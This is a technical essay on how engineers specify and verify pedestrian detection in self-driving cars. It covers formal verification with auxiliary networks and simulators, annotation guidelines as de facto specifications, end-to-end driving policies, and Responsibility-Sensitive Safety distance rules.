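Cheng and colleagues studied a network from the car maker Audi that takes a camera image and returns the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network's output never directs the car far left when the road bends right. Since no formula over pixel values defines "the road bends right", they used labelled examples to train a small extra network, the *input property characteriser*, to recognise such roads. The characteriser takes as input the values in one of the main network's last layers instead of the image.

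Let f(x) be those values for an image x, let h be the characteriser, and let t be the remaining layers, so that N(x) = t(f(x)). The verifier searches for values v such that

v is in S, h(v) = 1, and t(v) is a harmful output.

If the verifier proves that there are none, and S contains f(x) for every possible image, then the network never gives a harmful output for an image that the characteriser accepts. The verifier doesn't have to handle pixels or the early layers, which make up most of the network.

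Engineers can calculate a set S that is certain to be large enough, but it is often too large for the proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the smallest and largest value of each neuron over the training images, and sometimes also the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. An unseen image could produce values outside this smaller set, so a monitor in the car has to warn when one does. In this *assume-guarantee* reasoning, the proof assumes that f(x) lies in S, and the monitor checks that assumption while the car drives.

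Using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, the network never suggests going far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which matters just as much because that would also take the car off the road. The network may not make this mistake, since the values the verifier found may not come from any image, but they suspect that the network has a limitation.

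They also assume that the characteriser is right about every image, including images outside its training data. If it misses an image that has the property, the proof doesn't cover that image. They write γ for the probability of such an image and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. For a rare property, this figure can be high even when the proof leaves out many of the images that have the property. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian within 30 metres and the characteriser misses half of them. Then γ is 0.0005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.95%, although the proof leaves out half of the images that show a pedestrian that close.

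The method is attractive mainly because it produced a result for an industrial network, whose early layers and images can be any size. Cheng and colleagues add that the monitor is useful even without a proof, because unusual values in the last layers may mean that the car has left its operational design domain or that the training data are incomplete.

### A simulator that draws the images

Girard-Satabin and colleagues approach the problem from the other side. Nobody can write a formula that recognises pedestrians, but a simulator is a program that draws them. It is a function g that takes a description s of a scene and returns an image g(s). The description lists the road, the weather, the number of pedestrians and where each one stands. The property becomes

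for every scene s with a pedestrian within 30 metres, N(g(s)) reports one.

The verifier treats N∘g, the simulator followed by the network, as a single function. The distance is now an entry in s, so it is clear that the property covers the child at 24 metres and not the adult at 36.

They suggest two separate proofs, one that perception recovers the relevant parts of s to within a stated error, and one that the planner acts safely on the result. A car maker could then do the perception proof once and repeat only the planner proof for a country with different traffic rules.

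Girard-Satabin and colleagues' own demonstration uses tiny images. A short Python script draws white one-pixel obstacles on a black background, and the network must signal a change of direction if there is an obstacle in the bottom half. They proved that the network always does so. The solver z3 took 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5 and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. The three other solvers they tried did not finish the largest case within an hour. A colour image of 752 by 480 pixels has 22,000 times as many inputs as the 7 by 7 image. The demonstration also avoids the original difficulty, as they acknowledge, because "a white pixel in the bottom half" is a complete formula for an obstacle.

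Engineers who use this method must trust that the simulated images are realistic and that the scenes are varied enough. Strictly speaking, the proof covers almost no real photographs, because a photograph almost never matches a rendered image in every pixel. Greater realism also makes the proof harder. Girard-Satabin and colleagues expect a realistic scene description to have thousands or even millions of variables.

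In return, engineers get a definition of "pedestrian" that does not depend on any classifier, and every counterexample comes with the scene that produced it. Many developers already run tests in simulators, and a proof would extend their coverage to every scene the simulator can draw.

### A second network as the specification

Xie and colleagues propose training a separate network K, the *specification network*, to recognise the object in question. The property is then

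for every image x, if K(x) is "yes", N(x) reports a pedestrian.

The language NESAL lets engineers combine such networks with ordinary logic, and an existing verifier needed few changes to support it.

In one experiment, K recognised a single type of traffic sign and N had to classify it correctly. The images measured 16 by 16 pixels, and the networks had 15 and 36 hidden neurons. The verifier proved the property in every case. With handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. Xie and colleagues believe the results differed because the traffic sign images had low resolution. However, the property would also be true if K never output "yes", and they do not report how accurate their specification networks were. If a sign appears in one image out of ten, a network that always outputs "no" is right 90% of the time.

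They also use a specification network to keep the search close to realistic images. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, usually does badly on images unlike its training data, so the property can exclude images that the autoencoder reproduces poorly. For handwritten digits, the counterexamples were often random noise without this condition but looked more like digits with it, which makes them more useful to a developer. The condition may also exclude pedestrians who look unlike the training data, as SMIRK's safety cage excluded the construction worker.

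### When both networks miss the same pedestrian

The next table compares the four substitutes, applied to the pedestrian property.

| Substitute | Images covered | What a proof shows | What engineers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ball | Those within ε of a labelled image x₀ | The answer is the same for all of them | The label, and that the labelled images represent the road |
| Characteriser | Those with h(f(x)) = 1 and f(x) in S | N reports a pedestrian in all of them | That h overlooks almost no pedestrians, and that the car can react safely to the monitor |
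| Simulator | Those equal to g(s) for a scene s with a pedestrian within 30 m | N reports a pedestrian in all of them | That the images are realistic and the scenes varied enough |
| Specification network | Those with K(x) = "yes" | N reports a pedestrian whenever K does | That K overlooks almost no pedestrians |

The characteriser and the specification network are circular in the same way. If K and N miss the same pedestrian, K(x) is "no", the property requires nothing of N, and the proof succeeds. A proof therefore shows only that N misses no pedestrian whom K finds. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns more generally that a model may provably meet its formal specification and still not do what the user intended. In one of its examples, a network reads three images of digits and is trained only to make its first two answers add up to the third,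 which it can do by answering "zero" to every image.

Xie and colleagues advise training K and N on different data, and preferably giving them different architectures, to reduce shared errors. This helps if, say, only one dataset lacks construction workers, but less if both sets of annotators followed the same guidelines.

A characteriser cannot be independent in this way because it reads the values that N calculates. If an image with a pedestrian and one without produce the same values in that layer, h must give the same answer for both. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characteriser for traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain that a network's last layers tend to lose information that its output does not depend on. A detector that misses a pedestrian may have lost the relevant information in the same way, in which case the characteriser misses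 the pedestrian too.

The proof also requires N to copy K's false alarms. If K mistakes a traffic cone for a person, N must report a person as well, which could cause ghost braking. When the verifier finds a disagreement, somebody has to look at the image to decide which network is wrong.

Specification networks can still be useful if K is much better tested than N. K also misses every pedestrian that N misses, so N's miss rate cannot exceed K's on any set of images. Engineers could measure N's miss rate directly on the images they used to test K, but developers retrain N often and may be unable to repeat a very large test each time. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. They could test K once on millions of images, and K's miss rate would then be an upper limit on those images for each new version of N that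 passed the proof.

### What recent proofs cover

Most recent results concern norm balls. The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues describes six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. One sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten categories with 83.5% accuracy. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel value. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 57.2% and the verifier proved the result for 35.5% of the images. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each image, and about 5% of all attempts ran out of time.

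Some networks in the competition are as large as those in practical use. One set of 18 tasks uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but some of these tasks allow only a single pixel to change. Another set has 1.2 million inputs, more than the 752-by-480 image. The competition can include tasks that no tool has solved, although α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof. One set of image classification tasks uses vision transformers, a newer type of network, but these have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly.

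Several other competition tasks use the simulator idea but replace g with a trained generator. In one set, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that represent everything else in the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels. The developers also trained the two networks together, so both could encode the same wrong apparent size for a vehicle at 20 metres, and the property would still hold.

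Work on more realistic simulators has made progress with g. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) calculates bounds on all the images a camera could take from a continuous range of positions. Its scenes consist of up to 750,000 small coloured blobs, a format that can reproduce real places in detail. Engineers still need a separate proof that a detector handles every image within the bounds.

Two papers from 2025 connect images to the movement of a whole system. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* derives pixel bounds from the geometry of a scene, but its test cases are standard control exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* includes an example of a car braking in the CARLA simulator. The method replaces the simulator with a learned model that predicts the camera images,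 so engineers have to trust that model's predictions.

None of these results shows that a detector of practical size reports every pedestrian within 30 metres, even in a simulator. The proofs for large networks allow only small changes to an image or a few inputs to a generator. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van changes far more of the image than these proofs allow.

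## Labels and annotation guidelines as the working specification

Since no formula defines "pedestrian", developers give annotators recorded images and written instructions for drawing a box around each person. These boxes are the labels the network trains on, and testers count any difference from them as an error. If the instructions leave out people in wheelchairs, a network can miss every wheelchair user and still get a perfect score.

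*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and others, tries to define "pedestrian" with a dictionary. Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot" excludes wheelchair users. If engineers write "person" instead, the dictionary defines that as "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. The paper concludes that the dataset is part of the system specification, and that for some functions it may be the only specification. The data must then meet the standards that apply to written requirements, such as correctness, completeness and consistency.

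### Who counts as a pedestrian

The public dataset nuScenes consists of 1,000 driving scenes. Researchers had used it for years before *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) gave details of its creation that no academic work had documented.

The dataset's annotators used separate categories for adults, children, construction workers, police officers, wheelchair users and several others. Its detection benchmark counts the first four as pedestrians but leaves out wheelchair users, pushchairs and people on small vehicles such as scooters. The benchmark doesn't penalise a detector for missing all of these, but a car that relies on that detector may hit them. If the scoring program keeps detections in those places, it even counts a false positive when a detector correctly reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian.

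The proportions of labels in a dataset also matter. The *data card nuScenes* lists 208,240 boxes for adults, 2,066 for children and 503 for wheelchair users. Children make up less than 1% of the boxes in the four pedestrian categories, so a detector that missed every child could still find 99% of the pedestrians.

Other guidelines classify road users differently. The *Private Docs Introduction* from the annotation company Scale AI puts wheelchair users in a pedestrian class and people on skateboards or unpowered scooters in a class called "wheeled pedestrian". A cyclist's box includes the bicycle. These choices affect braking because a planner may use the class to predict how fast somebody will move. Annotators also need a rule for a person pushing a bicycle, as the woman killed in Tempe was.

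### Hidden bodies, distant people and unlabelled areas

The robotaxi company Waymo draws boxes around only the visible parts of a person in the camera images of its public dataset, according to Waymo's *Perception*. Suppose a 1.8-metre adult stands 15 metres away behind a parked car, with only the top 60 centimetres showing. A planner that judges distance from the height of the box, and assumes that the box contains a whole adult, will place this person 45 metres away and brake too late. A box around the whole body avoids the mistake, but the annotator has to guess where the feet are. The dataset also includes three-dimensional boxes that annotators drew separately in laser scans, and these give the distance directly.

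Waymo cut those scans off at 75 metres. SMIRK's requirements apply up to 80 metres, so developers could not use the scans to check the last five metres. According to its documentation, the 3D detection toolbox MMDetection3D generally treats a nuScenes box as valid only if it contains at least one laser or radar point. This is sensible in training, since a network can hardly learn to find a person whom those sensors did not register. In a safety test, the same rule would exclude pedestrians whom the sensors missed, even though the car could hit them.

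A minimum size has a similar effect. Gauerhof and colleagues measured their overall miss rate on pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. In SMIRK's camera, a 1.8-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 32 metres and a 1.2-metre child at 21 metres. The braking example at the start required detection at 35 metres on a wet road, and this cut-off would exclude both pedestrians at that distance.

Waymo also marks "No Label Zones", such as the opposite side of a highway, where annotators draw no boxes. Its scoring code checks whether a detection overlaps such a zone, presumably to discard the detection. The zones save annotation work and do little harm where a barrier divides the road. Without a barrier, a person running across from the other side is counted in the test only after leaving the zone, when the car has less time to react.

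### Deriving requirements on the data

Engineers can also start from the safety requirements and work out what the labels must contain. In the crossing case, Gauerhof and colleagues require data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. They then check JAAD, the street video dataset they trained their detector on, against these requirements.

| Property | Example of a requirement | What they found in JAAD |
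|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings are of a type found on UK roads | The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe |
| Complete | Images cover a sufficient range of distances from the crossing | Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres |
| Balanced | Each relevant class and feature has a comparable number of examples | They lack information on the numbers for each feature |
| Accurate | Boxes contain the whole pedestrian and are at most 10% too large | Nothing describes how anybody checked the boxes |

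The accuracy requirements for labels follow from the performance requirements for the detector. To test whether the detector places a pedestrian within 50 centimetres, engineers compare its output with the labels. If a label leaves out an arm, a detection could pass the test and still be more than 50 centimetres off, so the labelled box must contain the whole body. This rule alone would permit very large boxes, which would mark free road as occupied and make the system unusable. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore allow a box to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that fits. They don't explain why they chose 10%.

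They also require a correct label for every pedestrian, because a network trained on images with unlabelled people may learn to miss people. JAAD has no images of people with disabilities, people with umbrellas, runners or fog, and it lacks variety in skin colour. They conclude that a public dataset of this kind does not meet their safety requirements.

Borg and colleagues adapted these requirements for SMIRK and replaced the word "sufficient" with testable criteria. The images must show pedestrians from every angle, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. A table links the data requirements to the safety requirements they support. It links no data requirement to the rule on misses in five successive images, although whether misses cluster surely depends on the training data.

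Requirements this precise make it possible to find violations. The scripts that generated SMIRK's pedestrians use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres a second, so none of them stand still. Borg and colleagues mention that stationary pedestrians are known to be difficult for some detection systems.

Another requirement calls for images of all types of pedestrians in the operational design domain. All eight of the simulator's figures appear in the data, but only three were used for training, and the construction worker that the safety cage often rejected was not one of them. The requirement should have specified which part of the data it applied to.

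### A box that is 10% too tall

A camera can estimate distance from a person's apparent height. The following table uses SMIRK's camera and a 1.8-metre adult.

| True distance | Height in the image | Distance error if the box is 10% too tall | Distance error if it is one pixel too tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 161 pixels | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| 25 m | 64 pixels | 2.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 50 m | 32 pixels | 4.5 m | 1.5 m |
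| 80 m | 20 pixels | 7.3 m | 3.8 m |

At 50 metres, a box that meets the 10% rule can put the pedestrian 4.5 metres too close, nine times the permitted position error of 50 centimetres. To stay within that limit, the box height would have to be correct to within 1%, or a third of a pixel, which annotators cannot achieve if they draw boxes in whole pixels.

The rules forbid boxes that are too small, so labeling errors can only make pedestrians look closer than they are, and a car that relies on the labels brakes early. This reduces the risk of hitting somebody but makes unnecessary braking more likely.

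Neither car has to rely on box height to estimate distance, because the car in the crossing case has a stereo camera and SMIRK has radar. The 10% rule is strict enough for a pedestrian's position across the road. If a walking person is 60 centimetres wide, the rule allows the box to be 6 centimetres too wide, which is small compared with 50 centimetres. A car with a single camera and no radar would need a much tighter rule.

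### Requirements stricter than the labels

Testers usually compare a detected box with the label by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. SMIRK's testers count a detection as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5. A label that is 10% too wide and 10% too tall has an IoU of 0.83 with the ideal box. If every label had this error, a detector that drew ideal boxes would fail a requirement of 0.9, and developers could meet the requirement only by training the detector to copy the error.

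The limit of 0.5 is very loose by comparison. A detected box with the right width can be twice as tall as the label and still count as correct, which would make a pedestrian at 50 metres appear to be at 25.

Wrong or missing labels limit the permitted miss rate in the same way. Gauerhof and colleagues call manual labelling error-prone but give no error rate, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlook 100 of them. If the detector misses 10 of the 9,900 labelled pedestrians, its measured miss rate is 0.1%. If it also misses the 100 unlabelled ones, its true miss rate is 1.1%. If the annotators instead label 100 posters and statues as pedestrians, a detector that makes no errors has a measured miss rate of about 1%.

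Engineers can review every image where the detector and the labels disagree. This takes much less work than labelling everything twice, and it exposes the posters as well as any pedestrian only the detector found, but it can't reveal a pedestrian who is missing from both the labels and the detector's output.

A second annotator helps most if their mistakes are independent of the first annotator's. If each independently overlooks 1% of pedestrians, both overlook only one in 10,000. But a person in dark clothes at night is hard for any annotator to see. An engineer quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) suspects that annotators label people less accurately on a rainy night than by day. Detectors probably do worse on such nights too, so annotators and detectors are likely to miss some of the same people.

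Label errors matter more when the permitted miss rate is lower. With labels that are wrong 1% of the time, engineers could still test, though not very precisely, the 3.8% miss rate that the stopped-car case permitted for independent misses. For fully correlated misses the limit was one in 80 million, and no human annotators work accurately enough to test that.

Simulated images avoid annotator error because SMIRK's simulator marks the exact pixels that belong to each figure. However, the label "pedestrian" covers only the eight figures in a catalogue.

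### How companies write and change these specifications

Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. They recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and personal contacts, so the results may not apply everywhere.

The interviewees could often work out how accurate the perception system had to be, but found it harder to derive requirements for the data and the annotations. One explained that engineers who know the vehicle function can estimate the accuracy it needs, but they would also have to know how the software works to specify how precisely annotators must draw. They therefore pass the requirement to the developers, who translate it again, and information is easily lost in the process.

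Written instructions also leave some cases open. Annotators who must record whether another vehicle is in the car's own lane don't know what to answer while the car is changing lanes. One interviewee described clients whose precise annotation requirements are practically impossible to meet with the data they send. Another said their company specifies many classes because nobody knows which ones it will want to combine later. The nuScenes categories show the benefit of this approach, since a developer can add wheelchair users to the pedestrian class without having any images re-annotated.

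*Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, based on ten interviews and a workshop, also reports a lack of guidelines for selecting data and of metrics for the right variety of data.

These specifications also change. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use *requirements debt* to mean requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date and that cause more work later. One form is semantic drift, in which a network gains new abilities through retraining while the written requirements stay the same. Another arises when a company installs a better sensor but does not update every requirement that depended on the old one. An engineering manager said that safety tests once common across Europe now vary by country, so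 several versions of the requirements have to coexist.

The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the quotations they print only partly support it. In most of them, the interviewees describe how fast the technology is changing. The conclusion that the documents fall behind is often the researchers' own.

Labels can go out of date in the same way. The annotation company Kognic lets customers keep several revisions of an instruction (Kognic, *Annotation Instruction*). Suppose annotators label 900,000 images before a company revises its instruction to count scooter riders as pedestrians, and another 100,000 afterwards. If the developers train on all of them, about nine in ten scooter riders in the training data will still have the old label, which contradicts the current written requirement.

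### Whether labels are enough

The best argument for treating labels as a specification is that people can inspect them. A reviewer who reads the nuScenes class list can see that wheelchair users are missing, whereas the same omission in a specification network would be hidden in its weights. Labels are also independent of the detector under test, unless annotators start from its output. They also settle questions that a written requirement leaves open, such as whether a child in a pushchair counts as a pedestrian.

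However, labels settle those questions only for the images that have them. Two networks can match every label in a dataset and still give different answers for the first image of a person with an umbrella. The requirement "Detect every person, whatever they wear" is vague, but it covers that person. According to Delseny and colleagues, it is an open challenge to identify behaviour that a network learns in training beyond its specification. They also point out that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown.

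Agreement with the labels does not make a car safe, because a person's label does not indicate whether the car is about to hit them.

It therefore seems better to use the annotation guideline as the definition of "pedestrian" and derive the detection distance and permitted misses from the car. Engineers can then check the guideline against the hazard analysis before annotation begins. If the hazard is hitting a person, a rule that excludes people in wheelchairs fails this check.

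## End-to-end driving policies, which have no perception output to specify

An *end-to-end policy* turns sensor data into a trajectory or a control command without having to produce a list of objects in between. Because pedestrian detections are not among its outputs, engineers cannot require it to output one from 21 metres away, and an annotation guideline cannot define "pedestrian" for it.

Engineers can still place requirements on the trajectory, check it with a separate program, train the network to report objects as a side output, or collect driving statistics. Each option reintroduces a perception requirement elsewhere.

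### Three designs

The simplest design has no readable intermediate output between the sensors and the controls. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) describes a highway car whose single network receives camera and radar data and outputs one steering and one acceleration command. The paper traces this approach to ALVINN, a 1989 project.

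UniAD, a research system from 2023, keeps the familiar modules for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction but trains them together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how UniAD organises these modules around the final plan. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), the modules pass each other *queries*, which are learned sets of numbers. Engineers can read boxes and maps from UniAD's intermediate outputs, but the planner works from the queries, so a correct box around a pedestrian doesn't guarantee that the planner has taken the pedestrian into account.

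A vision-language-action model outputs text as well as a trajectory. Before the trajectory, it might output a statement that a person is about to cross and that the car should slow down. Engineers could check this statement as they would check a detection, but they would also have to find out whether the trajectory depends on it.

### What the companies say they deploy

Tesla comes closest to the simplest design. In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described one large network that takes in camera video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion and produces the next steering and acceleration. The network also outputs vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries and text, which developers use to trace a wrong action to its cause. Tesla's *Article 39*, an application for exemptions from European driver assistance rules,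 calls the company's learned trajectory "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It bases its safety argument on collision statistics and on the driver, who must supervise the car. Elluswamy also described Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas, which have no driver.

Wayve, a London company, also uses end-to-end learning, as Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026. One of its investors, Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, credits Wayve with a "safety-by-design architecture" and expects robotaxi trials with Uber from 2026 and cars on sale from 2027. An undated Wayve job advert lists a clear and credible safety case architecture among the new employee's goals, so the company may still have been working on its safety argument when it posted the advert.

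Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues against purely end-to-end networks because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's own model, which passes learned numbers between its components but also produces explicit objects and a road layout. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

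NVIDIA offers a safety-certified stack for perception and planning alongside an end-to-end stack that runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, together with safety rules that the system doesn't have to learn.

### Safe distances for a trajectory

Those rules are called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed them as a mathematical model that engineers can read and check. The best-known rule sets the distance a car must keep from the one ahead. It assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at b_max, while the following car accelerates at a for its whole response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. With v_r for the speed of the following (rear) car and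 v_f for that of the front car, the distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars drive at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If the car ahead is standing still, the last term is zero and the distance rises to 35 metres.

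Mobileye wants regulators to choose these values, because they set the balance between safety and the car's ability to make progress. The values are also assumptions about the world, and they may not hold. On the wet road in the first braking example, the tyres could slow the car by only 3.4 metres per second squared, so 35 metres would be more than 4 metres too short.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof that cars obeying RSS in the direction of travel don't collide. The proof concerns a model of the cars' motion, and the safe-distance formula needs the true gap and speeds. If a car overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 1 metre per second, the calculated safe distance is 1.8 metres too short. If it doesn't detect the other car, it can't calculate a safe distance.

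In a simulator, engineers can apply RSS to an end-to-end policy by using the true positions of objects. On the road, they need limits on missed objects and on errors in position and speed, much as they would for a conventional detector. Mobileye aims for zero failures in the driving policy and sets a separate failure rate for perception.

### What a trajectory checker has to detect

A checker in the car must find the pedestrian itself. With the values above, it must detect a person standing in the lane from at least 35 metres away. It may not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist, provided it detects that something is in the way. The requirements must also limit false alarms, because a checker that reports a pedestrian who isn't there will reject a good trajectory and could cause ghost braking. The checker must also locate the lane because, as Mobileye notes, lane geometry strongly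 affects RSS decisions.

Waymo's layer is "AI-based", so at least part of it may be a learned component with its own requirements. Waymo calls the layer independent, but its earlier post states that the explicit objects that make validation possible come from the same model that generates the trajectories. If that model misses a pedestrian, the trajectory may be wrong and the check may still pass it, unless the layer also has its own detector, which neither post specifies.

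The required failure rates would be much easier to meet if a policy and its checker failed independently. In the stopped-car case, a target of one collision in 10⁶ hours allowed one failure in 80 million approaches, so each could fail in one approach out of about 9,000. But if the policy fails that often and the checker misses the car in one of every hundred approaches where the policy fails, both fail in one approach out of about 900,000, which is about 90 times the allowed rate.

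Mobileye tries to make failures independent by using cameras in one subsystem and radar and lidar (laser scanning) in another. It multiplies the two subsystems' miss rates, which is correct only if conditions such as bad weather or an unusual vehicle don't affect both. Tesla runs a copy of its network on each of two chips, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. This protects against a chip failure, but if one copy misses a pedestrian, the other will too when given the same images.

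NVIDIA's certified stack can serve as the checker. Its perception system outputs objects, so every requirement derived for a detector applies to it. NVIDIA's product page does not explain which one controls the car when the certified and end-to-end stacks disagree.

### Whether an object output constrains the trajectory

An auxiliary object output lets engineers set detection requirements again, along with the labels and permitted miss rates. These requirements protect a pedestrian only if the trajectory depends on the detection, and experiments give reason to doubt that it does.

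*MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of certain modules in a jointly trained planner made its planning only marginally worse, and attributes this to the planner's failure to make good use of them. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes similar findings for another planner, PARA-Drive, which depended on some module outputs more than others.

The test may explain part of this. Researchers often score planners by comparing their trajectories with what a human driver did on a recorded drive, and most of the time the right choice is to carry on as before. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner could reach state-of-the-art results from the car's own motion alone. On such a test, removing the pedestrian detector lowers the score only slightly, because the car rarely has to brake for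 somebody in the recordings. *MAP* proposes putting some perception modules back to improve collision avoidance, which suggests that removing them made collision avoidance worse in a way the average score didn't show.

Text reasoning did no better. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's motion and route lowered them sharply. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

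The most direct evidence comes from *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), which tested a vision-language-action model in the CARLA simulator on pairs of scenes that were identical except that one contained a hazard. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal visual data reliably distinguished the two scenes, so that data contained information about the hazard. Yet in every matched scene with the hazard 8 to 12 metres away, the planned trajectory entered the space the hazard occupied. At 8 metres, most trajectories braked almost to a stop, but too late.

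Whether such a result counts against the policy depends on the car's speed. With the friction and 0.3-second delay of the first braking example, a car can stop within 8 metres from at most about 31 km/h, and within 12 metres from at most about 39 km/h. In a second experiment, whose result doesn't depend on stopping distance, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed its planned speed far more than blanking out the camera images did. However, the classifier was a probe added for the study, and an object output learned together with the trajectory might influence the plan more.

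A network trained to imitate human drivers could learn to slow down for the wrong reason. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) explains that surroundings such as weather and traffic density affect both what the network perceives and what the human driver does. If drivers in the recordings mostly slow down in dense traffic, and most pedestrians appear there too, a network can learn to slow for the traffic. It may then fail to brake for a lone pedestrian on an empty road. The paper's audit method compares the network's plan with a physical calculation, but that calculation uses the perception module's outputs, so the audit leaves out any pedestrian the module missed.

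Engineers can turn the missing link into a requirement:

for every image x, if the object output reports a person in the planned path, the trajectory stops short of that person.

Both conditions are on the network's outputs, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and a monitor can check the rule on every image without labels. The rule has the same form as a specification network and the same weakness, since it does not constrain the network when the object output misses the pedestrian.

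Another option is to enforce the rule in code. *SparseDrive* (2024) notes that earlier planners adjusted their planned trajectories to avoid the objects that perception reported. The detections then constrain the car, so their miss rate matters as much as in a conventional system.

### Evidence from driving

Driving statistics seem to avoid the problem because they count collisions regardless of what the network perceived, but comparisons based on them can be biased. Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with its driver assistance system in 2025, and a major collision rate 40 to 69% lower, depending on road type, than for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla concedes that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the system off when driving gets hard, which would make it look safer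 than it is. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* rejects the headline claims in Tesla's earlier safety report, from November 2025, as marketing.

The application also lists 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision due to the system's performance. Even if those miles were a random sample of European driving, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate of such collisions is below one per 264,000 miles or so. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one per 8,500 hours, more than 100 times the target rate of one per 10⁶ hours. A trained driver could also intervene, so the result applies to the car and driver together.

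Collisions are rare, so Tesla also counts near misses, but this count depends on perception. Tesla reports 74 to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking in North America. Emergency braking activates only when its own perception detects an obstacle, so the figure leaves out any pedestrian whom both it and the driving policy overlook. Tesla's route tests also depend on knowing who was present. The car passed 99.7% of its tests at pedestrian crossings, but somebody had to establish who was at the crossing before deciding whether it had passed.

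In simulation, the requirement applies to the images. Wayve has a generative model, GAIA-3, for evaluating end-to-end systems (James, 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). Elluswamy says that Tesla trains its simulator on the same data as its driving network. If people in wheelchairs are rare in that data, the network may handle them badly and the simulator may seldom generate them. A simulated test with no failures would then be weak evidence that the network drives safely around them.

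### The argument over the interface

Elluswamy's main argument for end-to-end driving is that a fixed interface discards information. In one of his examples, a car ahead skids toward the barrier on a slippery road, away from the Tesla's path. A list of positions and speeds would show a vehicle getting out of the way, but the Tesla slows down before the other car hits the barrier and can come back into its path. A developer could add "skidding" to the list, but only after thinking of it, and the next case might be a puddle that is better avoided by crossing into an empty oncoming lane.

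Some measurements support him. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents a planner with a collision rate of 0.43%, against 0.71% for the modular planner UniAD. These figures come from recorded drives, where planners that use only the car's own motion can also score well. But the new planner also did much better than a second modular planner in simulated driving.

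The argument against end-to-end policies is that they make failures harder to locate and evidence harder to reuse. Tesla switched to end-to-end driving even though its earlier modular approach was "so much easier to debug", according to Elluswamy in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Engineers who retrain a separate detector can keep their evidence about the planner, but retraining a single network that does everything may change any part of its behaviour. Engineers can replay recorded failures in a simulator, as Tesla does, but this covers only situations they already know about.

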